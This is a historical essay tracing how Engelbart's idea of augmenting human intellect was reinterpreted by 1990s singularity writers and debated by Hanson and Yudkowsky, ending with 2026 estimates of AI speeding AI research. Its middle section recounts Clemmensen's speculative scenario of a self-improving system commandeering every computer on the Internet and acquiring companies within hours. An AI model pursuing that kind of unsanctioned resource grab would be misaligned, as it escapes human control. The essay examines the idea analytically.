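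In his lecture at that session, *Enabling technology*, Engelbart welcomed CritLink as a way to begin using links in both directions. His group had wanted to do this since the 1970s but had never found the resources. So by 2000 Foresight's programmers had built part of what his laboratory had planned and were working with him.

Engelbart still disagreed with the futurists about artificial intelligence after coming into contact with them. He told the colloquium that software agents would inevitably become smarter, but he did not picture them "automating" people's real thinking. He expected that people would have to become more sophisticated thinkers to direct the agents. He recalled that in the 1960s others had told him not to make his system so hard to learn, because computers would soon be clever enough to adapt to their users.

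Engelbart was closer to Vinge on interfaces. He praised the Archimedes Project, a Stanford group that built controls for people who could not use a keyboard or mouse. He thought its work was some of the most important research in the world, because everyone might eventually learn to operate computers through movements and senses they currently neglected. Vinge had also started from disability, suggesting in 1993 that even a slow link into the brain would help stroke victims and that artificial limbs were a step towards direct communication with computers. This similarity does not establish influence. If there was any, it would have run from Vinge, whose essay came first, to Engelbart. But Engelbart's laboratory had tested knee, foot and head controls in the 1960s, so he did not need Vinge to suggest looking beyond the hands.

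Andrew, an Australian participant in the colloquium who worked with Nelson on Xanadu and had also helped with Foresight's software, said that groups in several countries were building nearly the same hypertext tools and that almost none of them knew about the others. If specialists in the same field could reinvent one another's work in the late 1990s, a futurist could also reinvent something from 1962, so such similarities are weak evidence of influence.

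The most likely place for Engelbart and Vinge to have met is a Foresight Institute event. The institute's announcement of its September 2000 meeting listed both men among the speakers and participants at earlier events in the series, along with Drexler, Marvin Minsky and the inventor Ray Kurzweil. The list covers several events, so it doesn't prove that any two of them attended the same one, but it does show that they belonged to overlapping circles by then. Vinge still did not add Engelbart to his sources in 2005.

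### A late rediscovery

Several events brought Engelbart back to public attention in 1997 and 1998, four or five years after Vinge's essay. In 1997 he won the Lemelson-MIT Prize. According to his daughter Christina's notes on the annotation site Hypothesis, Christine Peterson of the Foresight Institute reported the ceremony for its newsletter. In the trade magazine editorial *A worthy prize winner*, Haavind (1997) wrote that Engelbart had envisioned a networked "human intelligence amplifier". So by that summer, a journalist was already connecting Engelbart with the term Vinge had used for his alternative to artificial intelligence.

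The 1962 report also became much easier to find. Engelbart told the 2000 colloquium that Michael Friedewald, a German doctoral student who later wrote about the laboratory's decline with Thierry Bardini, had tracked down the report in 1997 and converted it for the web. Before that, readers had to get a copy from SRI or a library, or settle for the shorter version published as a book chapter in 1963. The 1990s futurists did much of their reading and arguing online, so someone in 1993 could know the mouse well but have no convenient way to read the theory behind it.

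Other people interested in amplification also came to Engelbart's report late. *Intelligence augmentation*, an online notebook begun by March 1995, recommends Ashby's 1956 paper and his cybernetics textbook but lists Engelbart's report among works still to read. The same list includes an interview from 2021, so its author may have added the report at any time. Still, the entry shows that someone could study the subject, and know Ashby's version of it, without having read Engelbart's.

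Heylighen, a cyberneticist at the Free University of Brussels, directed a research group on evolution, complexity and cognition. In an undated message to a mailing list, he announced that he had "rediscovered" the report on the web and called it a "long lost" classic. "Rediscovered" may mean that he had known of it before, but he evidently expected his readers to find it new, because he followed the link with a paragraph explaining who Engelbart was and what he had meant by bootstrapping.

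## How the meaning of augmentation changed in the 1990s

The Extropians had been using the word "augmentation" for at least five years when Engelbart's 1962 report reached the web in 1997. *The Extropian Principles* (More, 1992) listed "biological and neurological augmentation" among the movement's aims in August 1992, seven months before Vinge presented his essay. Engelbart had mentioned only in passing that some research projects might use special drugs.

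Writers on augmentation can be compared by what they wanted to change, where the added intelligence would be, whether people would remain necessary, and how the process would end. This comparison tests the simple account that augmentation meant better tools in the 1960s and better brains in the 1990s. In 1962 Engelbart wanted to improve the whole H-LAM/T system (a trained person with tools, language and methods), and he assumed that the person would always be part of it. He described people who could cope with harder problems, but no final stage.

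### From team software to embryos

In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge suggested eleven projects for amplifying intelligence. He thought ordinary computer science departments could take on seven of them. Engelbart could have accepted most of those seven without changing his framework.

One of Vinge's proposals concerned hill-climbing problems, in which a program looks for the best solution by repeatedly moving to a better one nearby. It gets stuck when every small change makes things worse, even if a much better solution lies farther away. Vinge wanted displays and controls that would let a person's intuition help with the search. He also proposed letting teams of people and computers enter chess tournaments. Programs could already beat almost all human players, but he doubted that anyone had done much work on how a person could use a program to play better still. Admitting computers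 to tournaments had helped AI research, and he hoped admitting teams would do the same for intelligence amplification.

Vinge thought that the decision support systems popular at the time behaved too much like oracles, and that users should guide the program as much as it informed them. He wanted artists to treat the computer as a partner with its own competence instead of a labour-saving device. Other projects would free people from sitting in front of a computer and turn a team on a local network into what he called a "combination organism".

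Vernor Vinge expected the Internet to advance faster than any other intelligence amplification project, and thought it might bring about the singularity first. He believed the computer systems of 1993 would already have broken down under their own complexity if the people maintaining them could not consult one another on USENET, a worldwide set of discussion groups.

The other four projects would connect computers to the nervous system. Artificial limbs were the nearest to practical use. Vinge thought a direct link to the brain might work at 100 bits per second without much precision, because the brain could learn to use it. A link through the optic nerve might carry about a million bits per second, but engineers would need to know the fine structure of the visual system and place a huge number of electrodes exactly. Adding a link to the brain's existing inputs, instead of taking one over,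 would be much harder still. Vinge therefore suggested putting the connections in place in animal embryos, while the brain was still forming. He expected no amplification in the first years, but thought the research might eventually produce animals with extra senses and "interesting intellectual abilities".

The location of the added intelligence changes through the list. A chess player and a program are a team only during the game, but an animal whose brain had grown around a computer connection could not set the equipment aside, and its abilities would depend on how its brain had developed.

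Vinge imagined a singularity without advanced AI in his novel *Marooned in Realtime*, according to a mailing-list message by the Extropian Hal Finney, which Yudkowsky (1998) quoted in a reply. In Finney's reading, technology had given people something like telepathy, and they were joining into a group mind far more powerful than its members.

In the essay, the best outcome Vinge could imagine was that humans would become their own successors. People might then live as long as the universe allowed. But he thought that a mind of fixed capacity would come to resemble a repeating tape loop after a few thousand years, so it would have to keep growing until it felt little kinship with the person it had once been. He also expected minds to communicate much faster than speech allows, and to copy and merge parts of themselves. In that future, people are necessary as the starting point for something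 else. Engelbart's staff had shared a screen and a set of files without any of them becoming a different person.

### A programmer and a set of tools

In *Paths to the Singularity*, Clemmensen (1996) argued that the first superintelligence would probably consist of a computer system working with one or more people. This approach needed the least equipment of any these writers proposed, and Clemmensen expected some of the fastest results.

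He considered several other routes. He did not see how genetic engineering could produce more intelligent people quickly. Neural implants depended on the brain having untapped potential and lacking only a better connection, which he regarded as unproven. AI research seemed to him, as an outsider, almost entirely academic, with major gaps to fill. A partnership required no breakthrough in neuroscience or the theory of thought, and each improvement would be useful immediately.

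In Clemmensen's division of the work, people would set the goals, recognise patterns and make decisions, while computers would store and retrieve information, calculate, search for correlations and present the results. Licklider had divided the work in nearly the same way in 1960. Clemmensen did not mention Licklider and could have reached the division independently, since it follows readily from what computers did well in both periods.

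Clemmensen modelled his interface on video games. Flight simulators and *Doom* already presented information as fast as a person could absorb it. His software would turn a problem with many variables into a moving three-dimensional scene, using colour, texture and familiar objects to represent the remaining variables. The user would respond with a joystick and a microphone. Clemmensen thought existing hardware was probably good enough and that the software would be the hard part. When he asked a mailing list for the lost paper in 2002, he recalled having believed that new peripherals were necessary, but the copy that the writer Damien Broderick had kept and reposted contradicts this.

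The partnership would need only a small advantage at first. Clemmensen defined intelligence as "technical creativity", so a system slightly more intelligent than the best human could improve its own software, then use the improved software to improve itself again. Within a few hours it would be making the best possible use of every computer on the Internet. It would then acquire companies and order new machinery from them. This would take a planner of human intelligence between a few days and three weeks, but Clemmensen thought the system might need only hours. He did not try to predict what it would do afterwards.

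Clemmensen also claimed that the system could discover in an hour whatever humanity would otherwise discover in the next five years, which would make research about 44,000 times faster. He gave no calculation for this, and it is hard to reconcile with the partnership he had described. If people still made the decisions, they would have to make five years' worth of them in an hour, so their share of the work would have to shrink almost immediately. Clemmensen did not say when this would happen, though he expected the system to start with its human partners' ideas and eventually "outgrow" them.

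Two years later, Clemmensen (1998) repeated the idea in a mailing-list reply, writing that a set of development tools and a human programmer would form the first, rudimentary superintelligence, and that the Internet would supply the raw material for its "directed augmentation". Engelbart had used "augmentation" to mean increasing what a person could do, but Clemmensen used it for increasing the power of a system in which the programmer was one of the original parts.

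In the same message he expected Moore's law, the trend towards cheaper and denser computer chips, to improve several measures of computer capability by a factor of a million over twenty years. This assumes that capability doubles every year, since 2²⁰ is about a million. If it doubles every two years, the gain is about a thousand.

### The brain as a limit

Yudkowsky (1996) announced two essays in a November message headed *Sites*. One was "Staring into the Singularity", which he said would make readers grasp how incomprehensible beings smarter than humans would be. Papworth (2005), in *Eliezer S. Yudkowsky and Singularity*, quoted its opening lines as they stood nine years later. In them, Yudkowsky asks what happens to the growth of computing speed once AIs do the research, and he treats each doubling as taking two subjective years of work.

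Suppose AIs begin at human speed and need two years of their own time to double the speed of computers. The first doubling takes two calendar years. The AIs then run on the faster machines, so the second doubling takes one year, the third takes six months, and so on. The sum 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … never exceeds 4, so computing speed would grow without limit before the end of the fourth year. Physical limits would end this growth sooner. This also requires the AIs to do the whole job without waiting for factories or experiments.

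They would also have to do it without waiting for people. If every round needed a month of human thought, no round could take less than a month. Speed would eventually double about once a month, but it would never become infinite. For someone who expects this kind of growth, an unaltered human brain is the slowest part of the system, and better tools can't remove the delay unless they remove the need for human thought.

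Yudkowsky treated intelligence as a property of how the mind is built. In a reply of December 1996, he quoted the essay's definition of "smartness" as what someone finds obvious, immediately or in retrospect, and what he can invent and comprehend. Engelbart had defined his goal by the problems that people could solve with all their equipment. A good computer may help a person solve more problems without making anything more obvious to him, so the same gain could count fully toward Engelbart's goal while hardly increasing smartness in Yudkowsky's sense.

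The other essay was "Algernon's Law", evidently named after the mouse whose intelligence is raised by surgery in Daniel Keyes's story "Flowers for Algernon". Yudkowsky's law was that any simple enhancement of the human mind is "a net evolutionary disadvantage". The reasoning behind such a law is that evolution would probably have already made any small change that increased intelligence without a drawback. He nevertheless promised a practical guide to enhancing intelligence with the technology of the time, including how to produce a mind specialised for creative design and causal analysis. He also promised results but gave no figures in his announcement.

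Sandberg used evolution to reach a more hopeful conclusion the following year. He began his talk with the premise that transhumanists would need to "remove the limits of our brains". He argued that limited working memory restricts how complex a thought can be, and that slow learning makes it harder to adapt. These limits had done little harm to hunter-gatherers, and some had been useful, since a faster brain would have used more energy when food was scarce. Modern people have more food and different problems, so a change that would once have been a disadvantage might now be worth making.

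The evidence for such changes was much weaker than his premise. Most studies of memory-enhancing drugs had used animals, and most human studies concerned ageing or dementia, though a few had found benefits in healthy young people. Sandberg knew of no data showing that any drug improved intelligence or creativity. The drugs that seemed to help memory often worked only at particular times and doses, and too much made performance worse. Caffeine improved attention but made it harder to deal with contradictory information. He also suspected that someone who learned too well might remember details at the expense of general ideas. Algernon's Law predicts side effects like these.

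### The computer as part of the person

Sandberg classified methods of amplification as internal or external, and as hardware or software, though he admitted that the boundaries were blurred. Most of his scheme corresponds to something in Engelbart's.

| Sandberg's category | His examples | Nearest part of Engelbart's 1962 framework |
|---|---|---|
| Internal software | Memory techniques, study skills, logic | Language, methodology and training |
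| External software | Databases, software agents, user interfaces | Artifacts |
| External hardware | Paper, wearable computers | Artifacts |
| Internal hardware | Drugs, care of the brain's health, bionics | None, apart from the mention of special drugs |

Only internal hardware was largely new, and Sandberg did not think it was the most promising category. He called paper and ink the most powerful cognition amplifier known. Memory techniques could improve recall of some kinds of data by a factor of ten or a hundred, but they did not help anyone understand it. He thought that better hardware generally increased how much people could do, while better software could change the kind of thinking they did. He expected the greatest gains to come from combining the methods, with mental techniques designed from the start to work with computers.

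Sandberg departed most from Engelbart in how close he wanted the tool to be to its user. He wanted to move from thinking of the "computer as a tool" to the "computer as a part of ourselves". A wearable computer would be on almost all the time, so its software would adapt to the wearer while the wearer adapted to it, and the two would gradually become a composite being. In *Information Management*, he described wearable computers as the beginning of a true "exoself".

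A computer could become part of the self without being implanted in the brain. Sandberg asked why anyone would undergo dangerous brain surgery and lengthy training when he could buy a good wearable instead. He also imagined a more invasive arrangement in which a wearable computer chose drugs to suit the wearer's task and mood. In a riskier version, the computer would inject them automatically.

More's statement of the Extropian Principles also attached a new meaning to a fairly traditional list. His 1995 version listed these means of biological and neurological augmentation: brain-affecting chemicals, computers and networks, guides to effective thinking, meditation, faster learning and applied psychology, and "soon neural-computer integration". Most of these are tools, methods and training. In the third version, *The Extropian Principles*, More (1998) kept nearly all of them and added software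 agents. He dropped neural-computer integration from this list but still named it elsewhere among the technologies that would speed up the transformation.

The means of augmentation stayed close to Engelbart's, but the purpose was now to leave the human condition behind. Max More sought to remove biological and psychological limits and regarded humanity as a transitional stage. In 1995 he expected people to eventually end up "merging with" their intelligent technology, and in 1998 he expected them to integrate it "into ourselves". The earlier wording suggests that the person and the technology become one thing, while in the later wording the person remains and absorbs the technology. He gave no reason for the change, which may have been only stylistic. The 2003 version, which appears in the Lifeboat Foundation's *The Principles of Extropy*, still refers to the nervous system, in the phrase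 "physiological and neurological augmentation".

Engelbart and More also disagreed about training. Engelbart had defended tools that took practice, whereas More wanted tools that "suit us rather than compelling us to conform to their workings".

Alexander Chislenko, another contributor to the Extropy Institute's publications, questioned whether the skin should mark the boundary between person and tool. In *Technology as Extension of Human Functional Architecture*, Chislenko (1997) wrote that he identified more with his writings than with the bacteria in his stomach. He classified an enhancement by its function as well as its position. His lecture notes lay outside his body but belonged to the activity of lecturing, so he called them a "functional implant". He also thought that a filter that highlighted a reader's own name in a page of text, too briefly for the reader to notice the highlighting,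 would feel like part of the reader's brain even though the device was external.

Chislenko suggested the term "functional cyborg", or "fyborg", for someone whose extensions stayed outside the body. By this standard nearly everyone was already a fyborg, and he added that humans without artificially created ideas in their heads no longer existed. Engelbart had likewise held that any competent member of a modern society was already augmented. Chislenko expected external extensions to predominate for some time because the body has no clean internal connections to which engineers can attach a device, while people can easily use new tools with their senses and hands. External tools can also develop independently of the body, and people can switch between them as needed.

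But Chislenko's account of what happens to the user is quite unlike Engelbart's. He observed that early tools were small and specialised, and people decided how to combine them. Later tools act independently, store their own information and exchange it with one another. He predicted that people would be left to create individual items and judge their quality while machines organised the whole, so that each human became "a specialized tool in the automated distributed system". He also thought people were already taking in nearly as much information as they could, and that almost all further growth in communication would be between machines.

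Chislenko expected personal identity to dissolve in the distant future. A person who could replace any of his parts might keep only his general goals, and those would drift too. Chislenko called such a complete change "death forward". The resulting world would look to present-day humans like "crazy functional soup".

### Collective IQ

Engelbart was still publishing while these ideas developed. *Toward Augmenting the Human Intellect and Boosting our Collective IQ* (Engelbart, 1995) explained his work to readers of a leading computing journal, in an issue that also featured Ted Nelson. His goal had not changed since 1951, and he wrote that the concepts in his 1962 report still guided him.

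Engelbart regarded the computer "merely as a supportive tool", and called the mouse, windows and shared screens secondary products of his framework. He thought tools had to develop together with what he called human systems (skills, knowledge and procedures). He did not propose changing the brain. He used "collective IQ" to mean how well a group develops, combines and applies what it knows. It was not a test score, and he gave no method for calculating it.

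Engelbart suggested practical improvements to the World Wide Web, which he thought had shown people only a small part of what linked documents could do. In the system he wanted, every object would have a human-readable address, from a whole library item down to a single character. Links would have addresses too, so people could comment on them as they could on documents. A link could also specify a view, such as a report's outline or a single statement in it. Different programs could work on the same file without converting it, so a project schedule made in one could be edited as a graph in another and sent as mail from a third.

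The features came largely from AUGMENT, the commercial version of NLS, which at its peak ran on more than 20 large computers across the United States. Engelbart claimed it had transformed how people worked in many organisations, but gave no measurements.

Engelbart's 1962 report began with the individual and his tools, while his 1995 article put much more weight on organisations, which would co-operate to improve their ability to improve. Vinge's projects for networks also involved more than a single mind, but he thought a network and its users might wake up as a new intelligent being, whereas Engelbart wanted the existing members of an organisation to understand one another's work.

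### The texts compared

| Text | What changes | Where the added intelligence resides | Does the human part stay necessary? | End state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engelbart, 1962 | Tools, language, methods, training | The trained person with his equipment | Yes | None; people keep improving |
| Vinge, 1993 | Tools and teams, then nerves and the developing brain | Teams and networks, then minds closely joined to machines | As the starting point | Successors who can copy and merge parts of themselves |
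| Engelbart, 1995 | Tools, skills and procedures, especially of organisations | The organisation or society | Yes | None; organisations keep improving |
| Clemmensen, 1996 | Software and displays | A programmer and computers, then the network | At first | A being beyond human comprehension |
| Yudkowsky, 1996 | The brain, and the machines doing research | An altered mind, or an AI | Not once AIs do the research | Beings beyond human comprehension |
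| Sandberg, 1997 | Mental techniques, computers and brain chemistry | A person and his wearable computer as one composite being | Yes, in the near future he discusses | Posthumans, whom he leaves aside |
| Chislenko, 1997 | External extensions first, implants later | A distributed system of people and tools | As a specialised part, for a time | Identities dissolve |
| More, 1998 | Habits of thought, tools and the nervous system | The enhanced person | Yes, but the person becomes posthuman | A "posthuman synthesis" |

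The column on what changes shows little evidence that the focus simply moved from tools to the thinker. Engelbart was still asking for better documents, most of Vinge's projects were software, and Clemmensen's first superintelligence had a joystick. Sandberg preferred wearables to surgery, and Chislenko thought implants were the most difficult enhancement.

The older texts went beyond tools. By the end of 1962, Bush had speculated about links to the nerves, Engelbart had proposed to alter people's "mental structure", and Poul Anderson had written fiction in which a brain was connected to a computer. Most of the ideas needed to augment the brain itself were already available.

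### Different goals and larger gains

Engelbart began with mankind's problems and asked what would help people solve them. He saw greater capability as a means, so it did not matter to him whether a problem was solved by a genius or by a committee with good files. Max More valued greater intelligence for itself, along with a longer life and freedom from natural limits. Clemmensen and Yudkowsky wanted to reach the singularity as early as possible. Clemmensen reasoned that if the resulting being was good, people it could have saved would die during any delay, and if it was bad, delay would probably not help. He concluded that almost all human activity except keeping civilisation running and working towards the singularity was "simply make-work". Engelbart's urgent problems do not appear in that argument, because the new being would solve them or make them irrelevant.

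The expected gain had also grown. Engelbart and Licklider had hoped that people might become up to about ten times as effective, while Clemmensen's figure was about 44,000. Others thought that no ratio could describe the gain. In a discussion with Vinge and Yudkowsky (Finney, Hanson and colleagues, 1998), Finney took up the analogy that a posthuman would be to a human as a human is to an insect. He pointed out that if the analogy held, trying to understand posthumans would be hopeless.

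Ashby had written of an IQ of a million and Good of an intelligence explosion, but both were describing machines. Outside fiction, the 1990s writers were unusual in expecting gains on that scale to begin with a person and his equipment. They could expect this because they had combined Engelbart's partnership between person and computer with Good's accelerating growth, whether or not they had read Engelbart. A person who thinks at a fixed speed soon contributes very little to a system that keeps doubling its speed, so either the person's brain has to change or the system has to work without him.

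This helps to explain why the 1990s writers saw the brain differently from Engelbart. He had doubted that limited native intelligence was what held people back, whereas Sandberg treated limited memory and mental speed as bottlenecks in their own right, and More counted biology among the constraints to remove. A modest goal is compatible with either view. Someone who wants engineers to work ten times as effectively can reasonably start with their files, as Engelbart did, and find out later whether their brains are limiting them.

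## Why Engelbart's tools did not take off: the 2008 dispute

In November 2008, the economist Robin Hanson and the AI writer Eliezer Yudkowsky argued on the blog *Overcoming Bias* over why Engelbart's laboratory had not pulled ahead of the rest of the world. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects their posts and some of the comments. "Foom" was their word for a very fast rise in ability. They mainly disagreed about whether a single AI could gain ability so fast that it outran human society. They discussed Engelbart because he had tried to get a team of people with computers to improve itself.

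### An imaginary toolmaker and a real one

Hanson began with an imaginary company called UberTool. People use tools to improve other tools, and sometimes different kinds of tools help improve each other in a loop. If the loop is short and each tool helps the next a great deal, the whole set can improve quickly for a while. Hanson thought these bursts usually ended soon, and that no more than three in history had substantially changed how fast the world economy grew.

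UberTool's managers think they have found a set of tools that could start another storm. They plan to spend millions developing them, selling a few minor patents but keeping the main improvements to themselves. The staff will use each improvement to make the next, until the company's costs are so low that it can enter and dominate most industries. Hanson asked his readers to judge this plan as venture capitalists. The possible return was so large that even a tiny chance of success might tempt them, so he asked what could convince them that the plan had even that chance.

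The next day Hanson named Engelbart as the person he knew who had come closest to trying it. Engelbart had understood by 1962 that computer tools could improve one another unusually well, had foreseen many of those tools in detail, and had led a skilled team for years. Hanson credited him with never suggesting that his team might take over the world, but thought the conditions for a takeoff had looked nearly perfect.

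Engelbart's team did not displace anyone. Hanson concluded that its tools had not made it radically productive, even at improving those tools. He doubted that the team had missed some key insight, and thought that travelling through time to see modern software would have made little difference to Engelbart. Most tools need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of people who build and use them. Hanson then asked why anyone should expect a small team of AIs, or a single one, to succeed in this way.

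Hanson was partly wrong when he wrote that Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and that his team dispersed. Several important members did leave for Xerox, but ARPA and the Air Force paid for the work until 1977, and the staff reached about 45 in 1976. The team therefore had longer to pull ahead than Hanson thought, which slightly strengthens his argument. But the team spent much of the extra time on applications for outside customers, so those years were a poor test of bootstrapping.

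### The work that tools do not reach

Yudkowsky at first wondered how anyone could take over the world with a mouse. He understood Hanson's choice after reading the opening of Engelbart's 1962 report, and replied on 26 November in a post called "Engelbart: Insufficiently Recursive".

Yudkowsky thought Engelbart had made the same mistake as the AI researchers of his time. People notice the words and symbols they use in thinking, but they can't observe the brain processes that carry out most of their thinking. For example, a person can say "apple" and picture an apple upside down without being able to observe how the visual cortex produces the picture. AI researchers had tried to reproduce the symbols and had badly underestimated everything else. Yudkowsky suspected that Engelbart, who wanted to help people manipulate symbols, had overestimated how much this would help them think.

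His example was cut and paste, which he agreed was far better than retyping. But it can reduce only the labour of struggling with the typewriter. If Engelbart overestimated that share of the intellectual labour of writing by a factor of ten, an expected gain of 20 percent becomes 2 percent. The writer still has to find good arguments and good sentences, and may do so away from the computer.

Yudkowsky invented these figures as an illustration, and the true share of clerical work could be much larger. Licklider found in his time study that preparation took up about 85 percent of his thinking time. But he tracked only the hours he regarded as work, so the study would have missed any ideas he had at other times. Faster preparation would also have given him more graphs to understand without making him better at understanding them.

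Yudkowsky admitted that he was reading heavily between the lines of one paper. Engelbart had considered unconscious processes and never expected tools to do much without new concepts, methods and training, which answers the charge that he cared only about visible symbols. But Engelbart had no evidence that his methods would improve the unconscious part of the work.

### When gains die out and when they compound

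Yudkowsky used the example of an optimising compiler to explain why a useful tool may not lead to a takeoff. A compiler translates a program into instructions that a machine can execute, and an optimising compiler also makes the program run faster. A programmer can use the compiler to optimise its own code. The new version runs faster but uses the same methods to speed up programs, so running it on its own code again produces no further speedup.

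Yudkowsky then allowed for a compiler that usually runs out of time before trying every possible improvement. Suppose the first round makes it 20 percent faster, so it gets 20 percent more done in the second round. If the improvement is proportional to the work done, the second version is 24 percent faster than the original (20 percent times 1.2). The third is 24.8 percent faster (20 percent times 1.24), and later versions approach 25 percent.

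In general, let *g* be the first gain and *k* the ratio of each further gain to the one before. The total is *g* + *gk* + *gk*² + *gk*³ + …, which equals *g*/(1 − *k*) when *k* is less than 1. For the compiler, *g* is 20 percent and *k* is 0.2, so the total is 20/0.8, or 25 percent. If *k* is 1, every round adds as much as the first, and if *k* is greater than 1, every round adds more than the last. Physicists also use *k* for nuclear chain reactions, where it is the average number of new fissions that each fission causes.

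The table shows the total gain for several values of *k*, starting with 20 percent each time.

| *k* | After 2 rounds | After 3 rounds | After 10 rounds | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 24% | 24.8% | 25% | 25% |
| 0.8 | 36% | 48.8% | 89% | 100% |
| 1 | 40% | 60% | 200% | None |
| 1.2 | 44% | 72.8% | 519% | None |

A team with a *k* of 0.8 would eventually double its productivity. That would please any sponsor, but the team would not outpace the rest of the world.

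The day before his reply, Yudkowsky had suggested that a computer gives its user perhaps a 10 percent advantage in solving various problems. Hanson asked whether he really thought an office worker with modern computer tools was only 10 percent more productive than a 1950 worker without them, even at creating better computer tools. Yudkowsky answered that office work was the wrong thing to measure. An office could become 50 percent more productive and still have a *k* near zero if its staff did not use the gain to make better tools. He pointed out that some programmers still swore by Emacs, a text editor from the 1970s, and doubted that computer science would be far behind without the mouse.

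### Progress from outside

A small team also gets most of its progress from other people. Engelbart's programmers could rewrite NLS, but they depended on other companies for the computer and the electricity. Yudkowsky supposed that a group creates 1 percent of the progress it uses. If its tools make its own work 50 percent more productive, its overall progress rises by only 0.5 percent. He thought nobody would notice such a gain, because companies and universities routinely obstruct their scientists enough to waste more than 10 percent of their potential.

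Yudkowsky did not combine this calculation with the one about the typewriter, but the two effects can multiply. If an expected gain of 20 percent shrinks to 2 percent and then applies to only 1 percent of progress, the overall gain is 0.02 percent.

He also imagined a team facing a world with a thousand times as many brains. Its tools make it 50 percent more productive, which leads to a further gain of 10 percent and then 1 percent. The team ends up about 1.67 times as productive as before, but the rest of the world still has about 600 times its capacity. The team would have a small private advantage on top of the progress everyone shares if it kept the tools secret, but selling them would give everyone else the same advantage.

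Hanson and Yudkowsky largely agreed about this dependence but not about whether it would last. Hanson thought information had come to leak more easily over history, partly because competitors share standards, and that this made it harder for one competitor to dominate. Yudkowsky thought a system could escape this dependence by doing the outsiders' work itself. An advanced nanotechnology factory, for example, might make its own parts and solar cells. But he did not think owning a chip factory and a power station would have been enough for Engelbart, because using computers to make computers did not give a large enough return to keep *k* above 1.

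### Rewiring the brain

Yudkowsky also thought Engelbart had imagined everyone using computers as he would have used them himself. His example was the shutdown menu in Microsoft's Windows Vista. Forty-three people had a say in it and debated it for over a year, and the result was unimpressive. He thought the web might have become the forum for informed criticism that Drexler wanted if the average user had been Drexler, but that no software could turn an average person into Drexler or Engelbart. To do that, he wrote, one would very probably have to "reach into the brain and rewire neural circuitry directly".

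That remark shows how the meaning of augmentation had changed. Engelbart would have counted it a success if an average engineer solved a harder problem with better files and better colleagues. Yudkowsky asked whether the engineer had become someone who could have invented the files, a standard close to his 1996 definition of smartness.

Yudkowsky arranged the sources of ability in five levels. Evolution produced the brain, the brain's hidden processes allow people to learn skills such as scientific method, those skills produce knowledge, and people apply the knowledge to particular problems. A change at one level affects every later level, so he expected the largest gains from changes to the earliest levels. Engelbart worked mainly on skills, knowledge and the tools for using them. Yudkowsky thought the mouse might have started a takeoff if each click had raised Engelbart's IQ by a point.

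He wanted to explain why an AI that could rewrite its own code might succeed where Engelbart's staff had failed, and was not recommending brain surgery. He gave no evidence that changes reaching the brain through the senses, such as teaching and practice, could never make people much more inventive. He also set a higher standard than his own arithmetic requires. For *k* to exceed 1, tools have to help ordinary engineers improve the next tools by enough, without turning any of them into another Engelbart.

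Hanson asked why only changes to the mind should count as recursive. Many innovations let people change something they previously had to accept, and each one creates new ways to improve everything else. Writing, for example, would qualify even though it did not change the brain's basic design.

One of Yudkowsky's examples supports Hanson here. EURISKO, a program that Douglas Lenat developed in the 1980s, used rules of thumb and could revise both those rules and the rules for revising them. It designed fleets that won a war-game championship. But its improvements led to too few further improvements, and it eventually stalled, even though Lenat helped it discard bad rules. Yudkowsky thought it lacked insight, the abstract knowledge that lets people skip most of a search. If he was right, people who could rewire their brains might stall too, because they would not know what to change.

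Engelbart's meaning of "augmentation" remained in use alongside the newer one. Nielsen (2015) quoted the 1962 definition in slides for a discussion with people from the Recurse Center, a retreat for programmers.

### The industry as Engelbart's success

Engelbart's laboratory may be too small a unit to judge his idea by. Engineers design chips with software that runs on earlier chips, and programmers use one language to write another and share their corrections over networks. On this view, the self-improving team that Engelbart foresaw is the whole computing industry, which did take over the world.

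Yudkowsky accepted part of this. He wrote that Engelbart had achieved much of what he set out to do, since computer mice had spread everywhere, but described the process as a broad, slow cascade that became part of ordinary economic growth. No company or country had gained a lasting lead in computing and used it to leave the others behind.

Engelbart wanted other people to use his methods, so the objection is a good answer to anyone who calls him a failure for not advancing faster than the rest of the world. It also removes the problem of outside progress, since the industry as a whole produces most of the improvements it uses. But the hidden work still limits a million engineers as much as it limits forty-five. Hanson would also have expected a large community to progress slowly.

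It is harder to say how much of the industry's growth came from better thinking. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026), a paper on AI improvement, explains that progress can accelerate even while each new improvement takes more work, because more people can work at once and share results instead of repeating each other's work. The computing industry had both advantages, along with much cheaper chips, so it could have grown quickly without making anyone more inventive. It also adopted the mouse and windows more readily than the handset or the long training, so Engelbart's full system has never been tried on that scale.

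### What one case can prove

The laboratory's history counts against any theory that says foresight, skilled people and tools that improve one another are enough for a takeoff. It does little to decide between Hanson and Yudkowsky, because both could explain the failure. Suppose the failure had a probability of 99 percent under Hanson's theory and 97 percent under Yudkowsky's. It would then shift the odds toward Hanson's theory by a factor of 99/97, or about 2 percent. Both men also wrote their explanations after they knew the result.

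Several other causes could have produced the same outcome. SRI was poorly suited to a long project, sponsors wanted applications, and new users found NLS hard to learn. Engelbart never tried to keep his tools secret or to dominate an industry, so his laboratory did not test whether UberTool's plan could work.

The most useful evidence would be the laboratory's own value of *k*. To estimate it, someone would have had to record how much time each version of NLS saved the staff in building the next, and whether that saving grew. Engelbart gave no such estimate, even for the move of NLS to a new computer around 1970. *From Grind to Grasp* counts self-improvement as recursive only if such gains continue along a series of systems, each of which helps to produce the next. NLS did help to produce its successors, but nobody knows whether the gains continued.

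### AI tools in AI research

Economists have begun to estimate this feedback for AI, because AI companies now use their models to develop new ones. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) studied a loop in which more capable AI helps researchers find more efficient algorithms, and those algorithms produce more capable AI. They asked when progress would accelerate without more researchers or chips.

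Their condition is that the product of three numbers exceeds 1. The first is the return to research, which compares the growth of algorithmic efficiency with the growth of research effort. They assumed that both triple each year, which makes the return 1. The third measures how strongly capability responds to algorithmic efficiency. They put it at about 6.5, using a scale based on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests.

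The second number measures how much a more capable AI adds to research effort, and they had almost no direct evidence for its value. But if the other two numbers are 1 and 6.5, it must exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15. Each additional point on the index would then have to make research about 15 percent more productive. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so adopting it would have to raise productivity by that much.

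Cunningham and colleagues compared this with a rough estimate of what had happened. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. At that time, studies had not established that AI helped engineers at all. In a 2026 survey, Anthropic's engineers reported that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points compounds at about 9 percent a point. Meeting the condition would have required about a tenfold gain.

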